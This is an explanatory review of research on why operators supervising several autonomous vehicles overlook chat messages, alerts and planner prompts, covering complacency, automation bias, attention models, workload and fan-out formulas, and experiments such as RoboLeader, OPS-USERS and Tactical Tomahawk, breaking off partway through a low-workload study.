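# Why operators supervising several autonomous vehicles fail to act on messages and alerts

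## How one operator supervises several vehicles, and how information reaches them

Armed forces and robotaxi companies run vehicles that drive or fly themselves for long stretches, and one person, the operator, often supervises several at once. The operator gets much of the important information through a secondary channel, which is any route outside the main task display. Examples include a chat message from a commander, an engine warning, and a prompt from planning software. In experiments, operators have left much of this information unused, and the experimenters disagree about why.

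Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory on a control station that is reasonably representative of the job. The operator sat at a single 22-inch monitor and supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles: the operator's own crewed ground vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. One window showed a map with the convoy's route drawn on it. Four more showed camera feeds, two from the crewed vehicle (forward and rearward) and one from each of the others. The last two windows showed text, one from command and the other from RoboLeader, a software agent that plans routes.

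Icons on the map marked possible problems ahead, such as threats, dense fog or heavy traffic. Command sent messages confirming that a problem was real or reporting that it had cleared. As the convoy approached, RoboLeader proposed a detour, and the operator accepted it or kept to the original road. RoboLeader's proposals were right only 66% of the time, so the operator had to decide which ones to refuse. Meanwhile, the operator had to scan the camera feeds for threats close to the convoy and answer queries about the situation.

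### From steering to supervising

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated systems, monitoring them and intervening when needed, instead of steering them by hand. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) divides the work into five roles, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: the operator plans what the automation should do, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes to correct it, and learns from the outcome for next time. The roles usually come in that order and then repeat.

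Delays on the data link can be too long for an operator to control a vehicle manually, according to *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006), written for a NATO task group. Limited bandwidth can also leave the operator with a "keyhole" view of the vehicle's surroundings, which makes the operator more dependent on what other people and the software report.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model of drone control with three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the middle one takes it from waypoint to waypoint and around threats, and the outermost concerns the mission, including what to do with the camera or other payload. One person can handle several aircraft only by leaving most of the inner two loops to automation. Even then, experienced military operators in the paper's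 simulations could direct the missions of no more than three aircraft, though they could monitor the health of up to 15. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can manage effectively, therefore depends heavily on whether managing means monitoring the vehicles' health or directing their missions.

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reports a test of OPS-USERS, a research system that keeps the operator in the outermost loop. One operator supervised three simulated aircraft, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked the hostile ones. When the operator thought part of the map needed more attention, they right-clicked on it and created a search task. The vehicles then assigned the task among themselves through a kind of automated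 auction.

How much the automation may do before a person agrees varies by system and by task. Engineers usually describe it with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 and that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) included in a broader framework. The right-hand column below follows from the scale but is not part of it, and it matters most for understanding unheeded messages.

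| Level | What the automation does | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the operator decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options (2), a few (3) or a single suggestion (4) | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the operator approves | The suggestion goes unused |
| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
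| 7–9 | Acts first, then reports as necessary (7), on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Acts alone | The operator has no part in it |

RoboLeader works at level 5, so it carries out a proposal only if the operator approves it. An operator who overlooks a good proposal loses whatever the detour would have gained. At level 6, the system would carry out the proposal unless the operator vetoed it in time, so overlooking it would have the same effect as approving it.

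*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic. In the spring of 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot screens were known to show false targets when batteries stood close together, and the three researchers judged 15 seconds too short for an operator to deal with these and also establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

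A single station can operate at several levels of automation at once. The OPS-USERS planner scheduled refuelling without the operator, yet every new plan and every weapon launch needed the operator's approval. Such combinations are one reason why the model by Parasuraman and colleagues lets a designer choose a different level for gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

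### Why one person gets several vehicles

The military wants to get more out of the same number of people. Draper and colleagues treat unmanned vehicles as "force multipliers" and give the example of going from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three. Chen and colleagues expected future battlefields to hold hundreds of unmanned vehicles, and noted that a soldier who supervises several of them will have other duties. Porat and colleagues add that managers want fewer operators in order to spend less on pay and training.

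*Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026), a short business article, observes that removing the driver from a taxi moves work into other roles, which affects costs. A large remote staff would therefore reduce the savings. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). According to *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026), these agents advise the vehicles but do not directly control them.

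### Messages, alerts and recommendations

Some messages that reach the operator through a secondary channel come from other people. In the OPS-USERS experiment, a simulated command centre used chat to give permission to fire, change the priority of targets and ask the operator how the mission was going. Such a message may be the operator's only source of the information, because the map does not show when a commander has changed his mind.

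Vehicles send status reports and alerts about fuel, engines, communications or a departure from the planned route. The operator can often check these against other readings, and learns from experience how often a given alert is false.

Planning software produces recommendations and requests. Examples include RoboLeader's detours and the replan button in OPS-USERS, which turned green and flashed, with a sound, when the planner had a schedule it rated at least 10% better than the current one. A robotaxi that meets a confusing road layout may send a similar request. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American companies in 2026, describes remote staff giving approvals or clarifications in such cases. An operator can have a good reason to reject a recommendation, so declining a plan differs from ignoring an order, even if the operator clicks nothing in either case.

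Much of the experimental evidence mixes these kinds of information. OPS-USERS operators dealt with chat and replanning prompts in the same ten-minute sessions. Cummings and colleagues combined the time spent on both with time spent on target identification and other tasks into a single figure for utilisation, the share of the mission in which the operator is busy. In the convoy experiments, whether operators should accept RoboLeader's proposal depended on what command had written. An operator who accepted a bad detour might have missed the message, or might have read it and deferred to RoboLeader anyway. A finding about "secondary information" from experiments like these may hold for chat, for prompts or only for the two together.

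### From arrival to action

Suppose command writes to the convoy operator that the fog on the original road has lifted, but RoboLeader still proposes a detour around it. The operator first has to notice the message while monitoring four camera feeds, then understand it by connecting it to the right icon on the map. The operator must also believe command over RoboLeader and decide to stay on the original road. If the message arrives before the proposal, the operator has to remember it until the proposal appears. Finally, the operator has to reject the proposal before the convoy reaches the turn.

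A display can help operators notice a fault without helping them understand it. Porat and colleagues had five experienced operators check the health of five simulated drones, at first by comparing 13 values per aircraft with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes on average. The researchers then marked each value as normal, warning or fault and put all five aircraft on the screen together. With this display, operators spotted a fault within about five seconds on average, but they were no better at finding its source. The sample was very small, though the change in detection was large.

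Operators can also see a signal and give it too little weight. In the same chapter as the Patriot case, Cummings and colleagues describe the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where hundreds of alarms and warnings went off in a short time. The plant's operators coped by concentrating on a few wrong hypotheses and disregarding information that did not fit. Forgetting is a more ordinary problem, and Frost et al. appear to have designed their task manager to address it. The software turns a chat message into a task on a list, and opening the task shows the original message, the time since the task began and the parts still to do.

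A mission log usually shows that a message arrived and that the operator did not respond, but not which step failed. In the OPS-USERS experiment, the interface recorded every action of 31 participants. Only nine evaluated the planner's new schedules at the prompted intervals, as instructed. The other 22 largely ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. Participants with military experience held negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, so some of the missed prompts may have been refusals. Others may have been due to distraction, and the recorded actions do not distinguish between the two.

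Eye-tracking can help a little to distinguish failures that look similar but may have nearly opposite causes. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) combined eye movements with responses and concluded that operators who saw none of the agent's reasoning were probably complacent, whereas those who saw the most were more likely overwhelmed by the information. They inferred this from where operators looked and could not directly observe what they were thinking.

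### Four terms

Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. For the convoy's operator, this means seeing the icon, understanding that it marks a blocked road and predicting that the convoy will get stuck there unless it turns off.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited capacity. Researchers measure it by asking operators about it, by testing how well they do a second task, or by timing how long they are busy, and these measures may not agree.

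Complacency means checking automation less often than the situation warrants, with worse performance as a result. The definition already contains a judgement about how much checking would have been enough, and researchers dispute whether the word explains a failure or just labels it. In the convoy experiments Wright and colleagues took quick decisions as one sign of complacency, on the reasoning that a fast answer reflects less thought. (A fast answer could also come from someone who had already worked the problem out.)

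Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue or recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Manzey and others in which an automated aid occasionally misdiagnosed faults, and about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why operators don't use information in secondary channels. The first is that operators who trust the automation turn their attention to other tasks, and so miss or neglect information they needed to act on. The second is that operators have limited capacity, so under a heavy workload they respond to what they can handle and get to the rest late or never. The third is that operators who have received many false alerts learn to discount all alerts, including true ones.

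## The view that trust in automation draws attention away

Suppose the convoy's operator finds that RoboLeader's detours usually work out. Reading command's messages about the road then seems less urgent, but the operator still has to scan the camera feeds without help from software. The operator therefore spends more time on the feeds and less on the messages. This works until RoboLeader proposes a detour around fog that has already lifted.

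Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed two groups of experiments and proposed a general account of such lapses. In the first, people monitoring an automated process missed its failures, which the experimenters attributed to complacency. In the second, people followed incorrect advice from a decision aid, which is called automation bias. Researchers had typically considered the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both arise when an operator with several tasks moves attention away from one that the automation seems to be handling.

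### The model step by step

At the start, the operator has some tendency to leave automation unchecked, which psychologists call complacency potential. It depends on both the operator's attitude towards technology and the system. The tendency is stronger when the automation is reliable, behaves consistently and takes over more of the job.

The tendency matters only when other tasks compete for attention. An operator with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by checking the automation. With several tasks, every check takes time from a manual task that will go wrong if neglected, while the automated task will probably be fine without the check. The operator therefore moves attention towards the manual tasks, perhaps without deciding to. The operator then either stops looking at the information needed to check the automation or looks at it without thinking hard enough to see that it contradicts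 what the automation is doing.

As long as the automation works, checking it less does no harm and lets the operator get more done. The model includes a feedback loop in which each period without a failure strengthens the tendency to check less, so the operator checks even less in the next one. When the automation fails, the operator doesn't know enough about the state of the system to step in. In a second feedback loop, an operator who discovers a failure trusts the automation less and checks it more.

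The second loop rarely operates when the automation is good. In a hypothetical case, if a planner makes one mistake in every 50 plans and the operator checks one plan in ten, the operator will catch about one mistake in every 500 plans. If a long run without problems leads the operator to check only one plan in 20, that falls to one in every 1,000. Some mistakes become obvious from their consequences, but in general an operator who checks less also finds fewer of the mistakes that would prompt more checking.

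None of these steps requires the operator to be lazy. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that favouring the manual tasks may be a rational strategy, particularly when the automation is highly reliable. This is one reason researchers dispute the word "complacency".

### The founding experiments

The experiments behind the model measured two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation although other available information contradicts it. An omission error, in most of this work, is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. Merritt and colleagues use the same term for a very different situation, in which the operator receives an accurate signal but fails to act on it. The three experiments below measured omission errors in the first sense.

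In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine was meant to detect system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed either low or high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

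After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with variable automation. The delay fits the feedback loop, in which the tendency builds up with experience. It is also notable that the constant group included people whose automation was constantly poor, so steadiness seems to matter as well as quality. (Merritt and colleagues summarise the effect as greatest when reliability was both high and constant.)

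In the same research, people whose only task was to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. The failures were therefore visible, and the participants with three tasks must have missed them for some other reason. Workload could explain this finding equally well, because three tasks are more work than one. But Parasuraman and Manzey's model also predicts a difference between the constant and variable groups, which workload alone does not, because both groups had the same three tasks.

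*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives some further support. The model, a network of simple units whose connections change with experience, reproduced the basic drop in monitoring and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and occasionally returning control to the operator. Such a network does not form judgements about automation, so a learned habit may be enough to produce the drop in monitoring, without a considered judgement that the automation deserves trust.

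Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), looked for both kinds of error in professional airline pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots made both kinds in simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes reported one wrongly. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. When the pilots later described their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This is roughly what one would expect from people who relied on the automation's report instead of looking at the instruments.

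A pilot who misses an event in an automated cockpit might also have missed it without an automated aid, so the error alone doesn't prove that automation caused it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this problem in their 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave only one group an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

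Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft's symbol passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of several gauges went into the red. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events needed attention. In the aided group, a panel in one corner of the screen announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events, and on six others its directive conflicted with the map or gauges. The experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right.

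| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The top row is the best evidence for the attention account. Both groups saw the same six events on the same instruments, and neither received a prompt. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events, and students without it missed 3%. The 3% looks low compared with the 18% of the other 88 events that the unaided group got wrong. This may be partly because any button press, even the wrong one, counted as noticing on the six test events. But both groups were scored the same way, so scoring can't easily explain the difference between them.

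The aided group still did better overall. Skitka points out that their average of 88.67 is almost exactly the number of events on which the aid was right. An aid can be worth having even if it makes people miss things they would otherwise have noticed. But the attention it freed didn't improve the students' tracking, and both groups found the work equally difficult.

In a follow-up, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the individuals.

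### How much of this is trust?

The students in the first experiment underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, and they underrated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount. Yet nearly all followed at least one wrong directive, and 23% followed all six. People can therefore neglect their instruments without trusting the automation, if trust means believing that it is almost never wrong.

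Differences between students fit the trust account better. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). Going by the label in Skitka's table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. In the text she concludes the opposite from the same correlations, apparently by mistake. The cause could run either way, because a student who never looks at the gauges will not find out how often the aid is wrong and may rate it highly as a result.

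Merritt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively. They also expect the pressure of other work to draw people's attention away from automation they do not trust much. In their own online survey of 475 people, attitudes towards monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check automation in imagined situations (a correlation of −.42 with complacency), but attitudes towards using automation to lighten one's workload did not. Answers about imagined situations are weak evidence of what people do at a console, but these answers suggest that trusting a machine and thinking it needs no watching are partly separate.

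Commission errors are another difficulty for this view. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the automation without checking easily available evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the automation anyway. A shift of attention explains the weak form well, but it explains the strong form only if people take in the contradicting evidence too superficially to use it. Skitka's first experiment recorded button presses, which cannot show whether a student who followed a wrong directive had looked at the gauge.

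In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure. Participants controlled a simulated process with a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other group no diagnosis. Both failures made performance worse, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. If reduced checking alone explained these effects, one might expect the two groups to suffer about equally, since both had seen the aid work perfectly. A defender of the model could reply that the group without a diagnosis knew it had to look for one.

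### Predicting where the operator looks

Parasuraman and Manzey's model describes a shift of attention without giving a way to calculate its size. Christopher Wickens and others developed a model for that purpose called SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, which Wickens co-wrote, give this formula for the probability that a person will look at a particular area of interest (AOI):

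P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

The capital letters stand for properties of the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person. Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. In the researchers' software, a change with no increase in brightness scores 1 and a flashing signal scores 4. Effort (EF) is the work of moving one's gaze, which the software calculates from the angle between the current and new points of gaze. Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something to change there. Value (V) is how important it is to notice the change, which depends on the importance of each task and the display's relevance to it.

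The made-up example below compares a map with a chat window. It sets all the weights to 1 and, unlike the formula above, multiplies expectancy by value. Multiplying makes sense if operators should rarely look at a display where hardly anything happens, even if the display is important.

| | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 − 1 + (3 × 2) = 6 | 75% |
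| Chat window | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 − 2 + (1 × 3) = 2 | 25% |

Each chat message has a higher value than each change on the map, but the operator looks at the map three times as often because it is expected to change more often and takes less effort to look at. Adding expectancy and value, as Gore and colleagues do, gives the map a score of 5 and the chat window a score of 3, which lowers the map's share of glances from 75% to about 63%.

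SEEV has no term for trust. Trust fits most naturally under expectancy, because an operator who has seen the automation catch every fault will not expect to find one by looking at the gauges. But applications of the model use the rate of events as a stand-in for expectancy, so they predict that any operator, even one who distrusts the automation, will seldom look at a chat window that rarely changes.

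In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested a version of SEEV that predicts whether people notice an event. They pooled 25 studies in which pilots in flight simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light. Pilots missed 48% of events that came as a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure. The model's predictions correlated with the actual miss rates at .73 and were within 14% of them in each of six conditions.

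The overall effect of surprise came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of first surprises and 23% of later ones. The 50% may be too high, because many of the studies of first surprises used a display that drew the pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. For events on the instrument panel, pilots missed 41% of both first and later surprises, so having met an earlier failure did not help them notice the next one. Of the events in these studies, a warning on the panel is the most similar to an alert in a secondary channel.

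Eye-tracking gives more direct support for the claim that attention moves. Merritt and colleagues describe several studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. In two others, researchers tried to remove the effect by moving that process to the centre of the screen, but it persisted. People in those studies can't have missed the failures merely because the display was off to one side.

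### From an unflagged failure to an unread message

In most of these experiments, each person supervised one simulated aircraft or one process. Supervising several vehicles involves more tasks and more places to look. If the model is right, this should strengthen the effect, but the founding experiments did not test that.

These results are harder to apply to messages. In the 1993 experiment and in the top row of Skitka's table, people missed problems that nobody had told them about, whereas an operator who leaves a chat message unread has been told. Skitka's aid did send messages of a kind, as prompts in their own corner of the screen, and trusting the aid gave students a reason to act on them. Students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of the events it announced correctly, compared with 82% for students who had to find the same events unaided.

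The trust account's predictions therefore depend on who sent the message. The account applies most directly when the message would let the operator check the automation. Command's note that the fog has lifted is like the gauge that contradicts the aid, and an operator who relies on RoboLeader may well neglect it. The operator would then accept an unnecessary detour, which is a commission error.

This explanation fits less well when the automation itself sends the message. Trust in the planner should have made operators more willing to respond to its prompts, yet most operators in the OPS-USERS experiment neglected at least some of them. They may have trusted the vehicles to perform well enough on the existing schedule, though this is less likely for the participants with military experience, given their negative attitudes.

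Some chat messages have nothing to do with the automation's work. When a commander writes that a target's priority has changed, no software is handling the matter, so the operator has no automation to rely on instead of reading the message. SEEV could still explain, without reference to trust, why the operator misses it, because such messages are rare and the chat window may be some distance from the map. An experiment could separate the effects of message frequency and trust by varying how often messages arrive while keeping the automation's reliability fixed, and then varying reliability while keeping message frequency fixed.

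## The view that workload decides what gets answered

On the workload view, operators leave messages unanswered because they are busy, whether or not they trust the software and even when they know a message has arrived. An operator who is choosing which missile to redirect cannot type a reply to a commander at the same time, so one task has to wait. If work arrives faster than the operator can finish it, some tasks will wait until they no longer matter.

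This explanation covers cases that the trust account has difficulty with, such as an unanswered message from a commander that a target's priority has changed. A backlog of other tasks can keep an operator from reading the message whether or not any software is involved. Leaving it unanswered may not be a mistake, since an operator whose instructions put chat last would be following them by ignoring chat when busy.

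Under the workload view, researchers can estimate how long a message will wait by timing each task and counting how often tasks arrive. They also apply the view to the opposite case, in which an operator has had so little to do for so long that attention has drifted from the screen.

### Busy time, neglect time and fan-out

Utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, depends on what the experimenter counts as busy. In the OPS-USERS experiments, operators counted as busy while planning, creating a search, identifying a target, approving a launch, or reading or answering chat. Watching the map did not count, so someone at 70% utilisation could have been occupied for the whole mission. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis at MIT, cites earlier research in which performance fell significantly once tasks took up more than 70% of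 the operator's time.

Two further quantities describe the vehicle. Neglect time (NT) is how long it can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to work with it to bring its performance back up. Together they give the basic formula for fan-out (FO), or how many vehicles one operator can manage:

FO = NT/IT + 1

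If a vehicle runs alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator has time to serve five others while it runs, so fan-out is 100/20 + 1 = 6. This works only if the six vehicles need attention one after another, with perfect timing. Serving all six would also keep the operator busy 100% of the time, leaving no time for a commander's messages.

In practice two vehicles will often need help at once. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, separated the resulting delays by cause. A vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem. It waits in a queue while the operator is busy with something else. It also waits when the operator has not realised that it needs anything, which the researchers attribute to a loss of situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell extended the fan-out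 formula to include the last two delays:

FO = NT/(IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1

WTQ is a wait in the queue, WTSA is a wait from lost situation awareness, and Σ sums the waits of each kind. If the vehicle in the example spends 20 seconds in the queue and goes unnoticed for another 10, fan-out becomes 100/(20 + 20 + 10) + 1 = 3, half the original figure. The waits depend on the number of vehicles, so a designer has to measure or simulate the waits before using the formula.

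Mitchell and his co-authors measured these waits in a simulation in which one operator managed four drones that had to destroy a set list of targets in limited time. Waits caused by lost situation awareness made up most of the total waiting time. They concluded that, because these waits are hard to eliminate, there is a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

This result fits poorly with the simplest version of the workload view. An operator who keeps a vehicle in the queue is busy with something else, but one who has not noticed the vehicle's problem may have had time to deal with it. Workload could still be the underlying cause, since busy people lose track of events more easily. The size of the delay alone therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from workload.

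The same simulation compared four levels of decision support. Performance was worst at the level where the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to spread out the work. Mitchell and colleagues explain that operators became overwhelmed because they used the predictions to try to perfect all four drones' schedules for the whole mission, when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. Operators can therefore create a good deal of their own workload, so the number of vehicles alone does not determine it.

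### How a queue makes messages wait

A simple queueing example shows how quickly delays can grow. Each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention every 120 seconds on average. Three vehicles take up 60 of every 120 seconds, so utilisation is 50%. If S is the average time a request takes and U is utilisation, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is:

W = S × U/(1 − U)

For three vehicles, the mean wait is 20 × 0.5/0.5 = 20 seconds. Five vehicles take up 100 of every 120 seconds of the operator's time, which raises utilisation to 83% and the mean wait to 100 seconds. Adding two vehicles therefore increases the operator's work by two-thirds but makes the mean wait five times as long.

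The example can include chat if we assume that messages are rare and that the operator reads one only when no vehicle needs attention. A message then waits for every vehicle already in the queue and any that join while it waits, so its mean wait is W/(1 − U).

| Vehicles | Utilisation | Mean wait for a vehicle | Mean wait for a chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
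| 4 | 67% | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 100 seconds | 10 minutes |

Each session in the first OPS-USERS experiment lasted ten minutes, so an operator supervising five autonomous vehicles could follow instructions exactly, know about a message and still not have answered it when the session ended.

The example depends on the simplifying assumptions that requests arrive at random, a single operator handles them one at a time, and handling times vary widely around the 20-second average. If every request took exactly 20 seconds, all the waits in the table would be half as long.

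A less obvious assumption is that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. This is reasonable for new targets or orders from command, but less so for a vehicle that has stopped and requested help, because it will not send another request until it has been helped. If each of the five vehicles runs for an average of 100 seconds between requests and sends none while it waits, the mean wait is about 20 seconds for a vehicle and about one minute for a chat message. The waits still grow faster than the number of vehicles, but much less sharply than in the table.

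Operators also differ from the server in the model. They hurry when work piles up, break off one task to start another and forget things they meant to come back to. They also choose the order of their tasks, whereas the example assumes that chat comes last.

### Missile controllers who answered chat first

Earlier versions of the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, could not change course after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can be sent to a new target in flight, so someone has to monitor the missiles and decide which to redirect. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports a simulation of this job with 42 Navy participants.

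Each participant had two screens. The right screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a bar for launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The left screen had a table for deciding which missile to redirect, as well as a chat box that was less important than the decision aids. The chat box delivered routine information, status reports from the missiles and "action messages", which required the participant to do something or report something to a superior.

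Cummings used the action messages to measure workload. They contained questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, or which missile could reach a particular target soonest. A slow reply indicated that the main task had left the operator little spare capacity, and a wrong one indicated poor situation awareness. The messages suited this purpose because Navy personnel already used chat, which was a primary means of communication between ships during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

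The reply times followed the pattern the workload view predicts. They indicated higher workload when participants had to redirect missiles than when they were only monitoring, and also as scenarios became more complex and more missiles became available. The accuracy of the answers did not differ significantly between workload levels.

Many participants, however, did not treat chat as something to fit in when they had time. The experimenters had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that answering chat was the least important of all their tasks. Many still answered every query before they turned to an urgent retargeting problem. (Cummings writes of "many" participants in the results and "some" in the abstract, and gives no number in either place.)

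Cummings then checked whether this behaviour was associated with worse performance. She classed a participant as "chatty" if they were still responding to an action message ten seconds after learning that a missile needed a new target. Chatty participants tended to score lower on an overall measure of the speed and accuracy of decisions (correlation −0.292, p = 0.008). Chattiness still significantly predicted lower scores in a regression that included the experiment's other main variables (β = −0.218, p = 0.015).

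She cautioned that the analysis was exploratory, because it was not part of the original design, and that correlation does not establish causation. The correlation of −0.292 accounts for less than 9% of the variation in scores. The p-value of 0.008 fits about 80 observations, whereas 42 independent observations would give about 0.06, so the analysis probably counted more than one session per person. Two sessions by the same person are likely to be similar, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

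The score also included decision time. A participant who was still typing ten seconds after a retargeting notice had usually started the decision late, so some of the correlation may come from how Cummings defined the two measures. The cause could also run the other way, if participants who found retargeting difficult turned to the easier questions in the chat box.

None of these doubts affects the observation that many participants answered chat first. That observation complicates any claim that operators simply neglect side channels. Limited capacity explains why something must wait during a busy period, but not which task waits. Under the instructions, chat should have waited, but these participants let the main task wait instead, so the queueing example assumed the wrong order for them.

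The messages may have encouraged this. They were direct questions that required an answer to a superior, and ignoring such a question may feel wrong in a military setting. The designers also considered action messages the most important kind in the chat box, although they told participants that chat was their lowest priority. Counting destroyed targets is also easier than choosing a missile. Cummings did not test any of these possibilities.

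Cummings's own discussion focuses on a conflict between two ways of paying attention. Concentrating on a task makes people less sensitive to events outside it, but watching for alerts requires them to expect interruption, which makes it harder to concentrate. Switching between the two takes time and can cause errors, and Cummings cites an experiment in which just reconsidering whether to switch tasks measurably impaired performance. A chat window can therefore add some workload even when the operator decides not to answer it.

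She also describes a fatal crash in 1987. Air traffic control contacted a Northwest Airlines crew with an updated clearance partway through a checklist. The crew received the message but forgot to finish the checklist, and they tried to take off with the wrong flap setting. The crash killed 154 passengers and crew.

The results may differ from those of OPS-USERS partly because of who made the requests. Most OPS-USERS participants did not consistently follow replanning prompts from software, whereas the Tomahawk participants had to report to a superior. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat everything outside the main display as one kind of low-priority work.

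### When there is too little to do

Vigilance means staying alert for events that rarely happen, and people usually get worse at it over time. Hart describes two air traffic control experiments in which people became slower to detect conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours. In a listening task modelled on sonar, response rates began to fall after two or three minutes.

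Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that sustained monitoring uses up mental capacity faster than it recovers. As support, Hart cites measurements showing that blood flow in the brain slowed steadily while people did vigilance tasks. Others think that monitoring demands too little to hold attention, so it drifts elsewhere. For example, an operator's mind may wander to unrelated matters, sometimes while their eyes stay on the screen. If the first group is right, a long watch with few events is a kind of heavy workload, even though utilisation would be close to zero.

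Boredom is common in drone operations. Hart cites a study of Predator crews in which 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom. But bored operators don't necessarily neglect messages. Hart also quotes a press account of a former attack-jet pilot, then flying Predators, who was likely to look for action by following commanders' conversations in secure chat rooms.

Hart converted the ten-minute OPS-USERS mission into a four-hour one to see how prolonged low workload affects an operator with several vehicles. The vehicles moved a tenth as fast, and there were only four targets to find, with one becoming detectable each hour. The planner asked for the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and had snacks, a second screen with internet access and whatever they had brought. Cameras recorded them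 throughout. Because of software failures, only 30 of the 39 participants had complete data.

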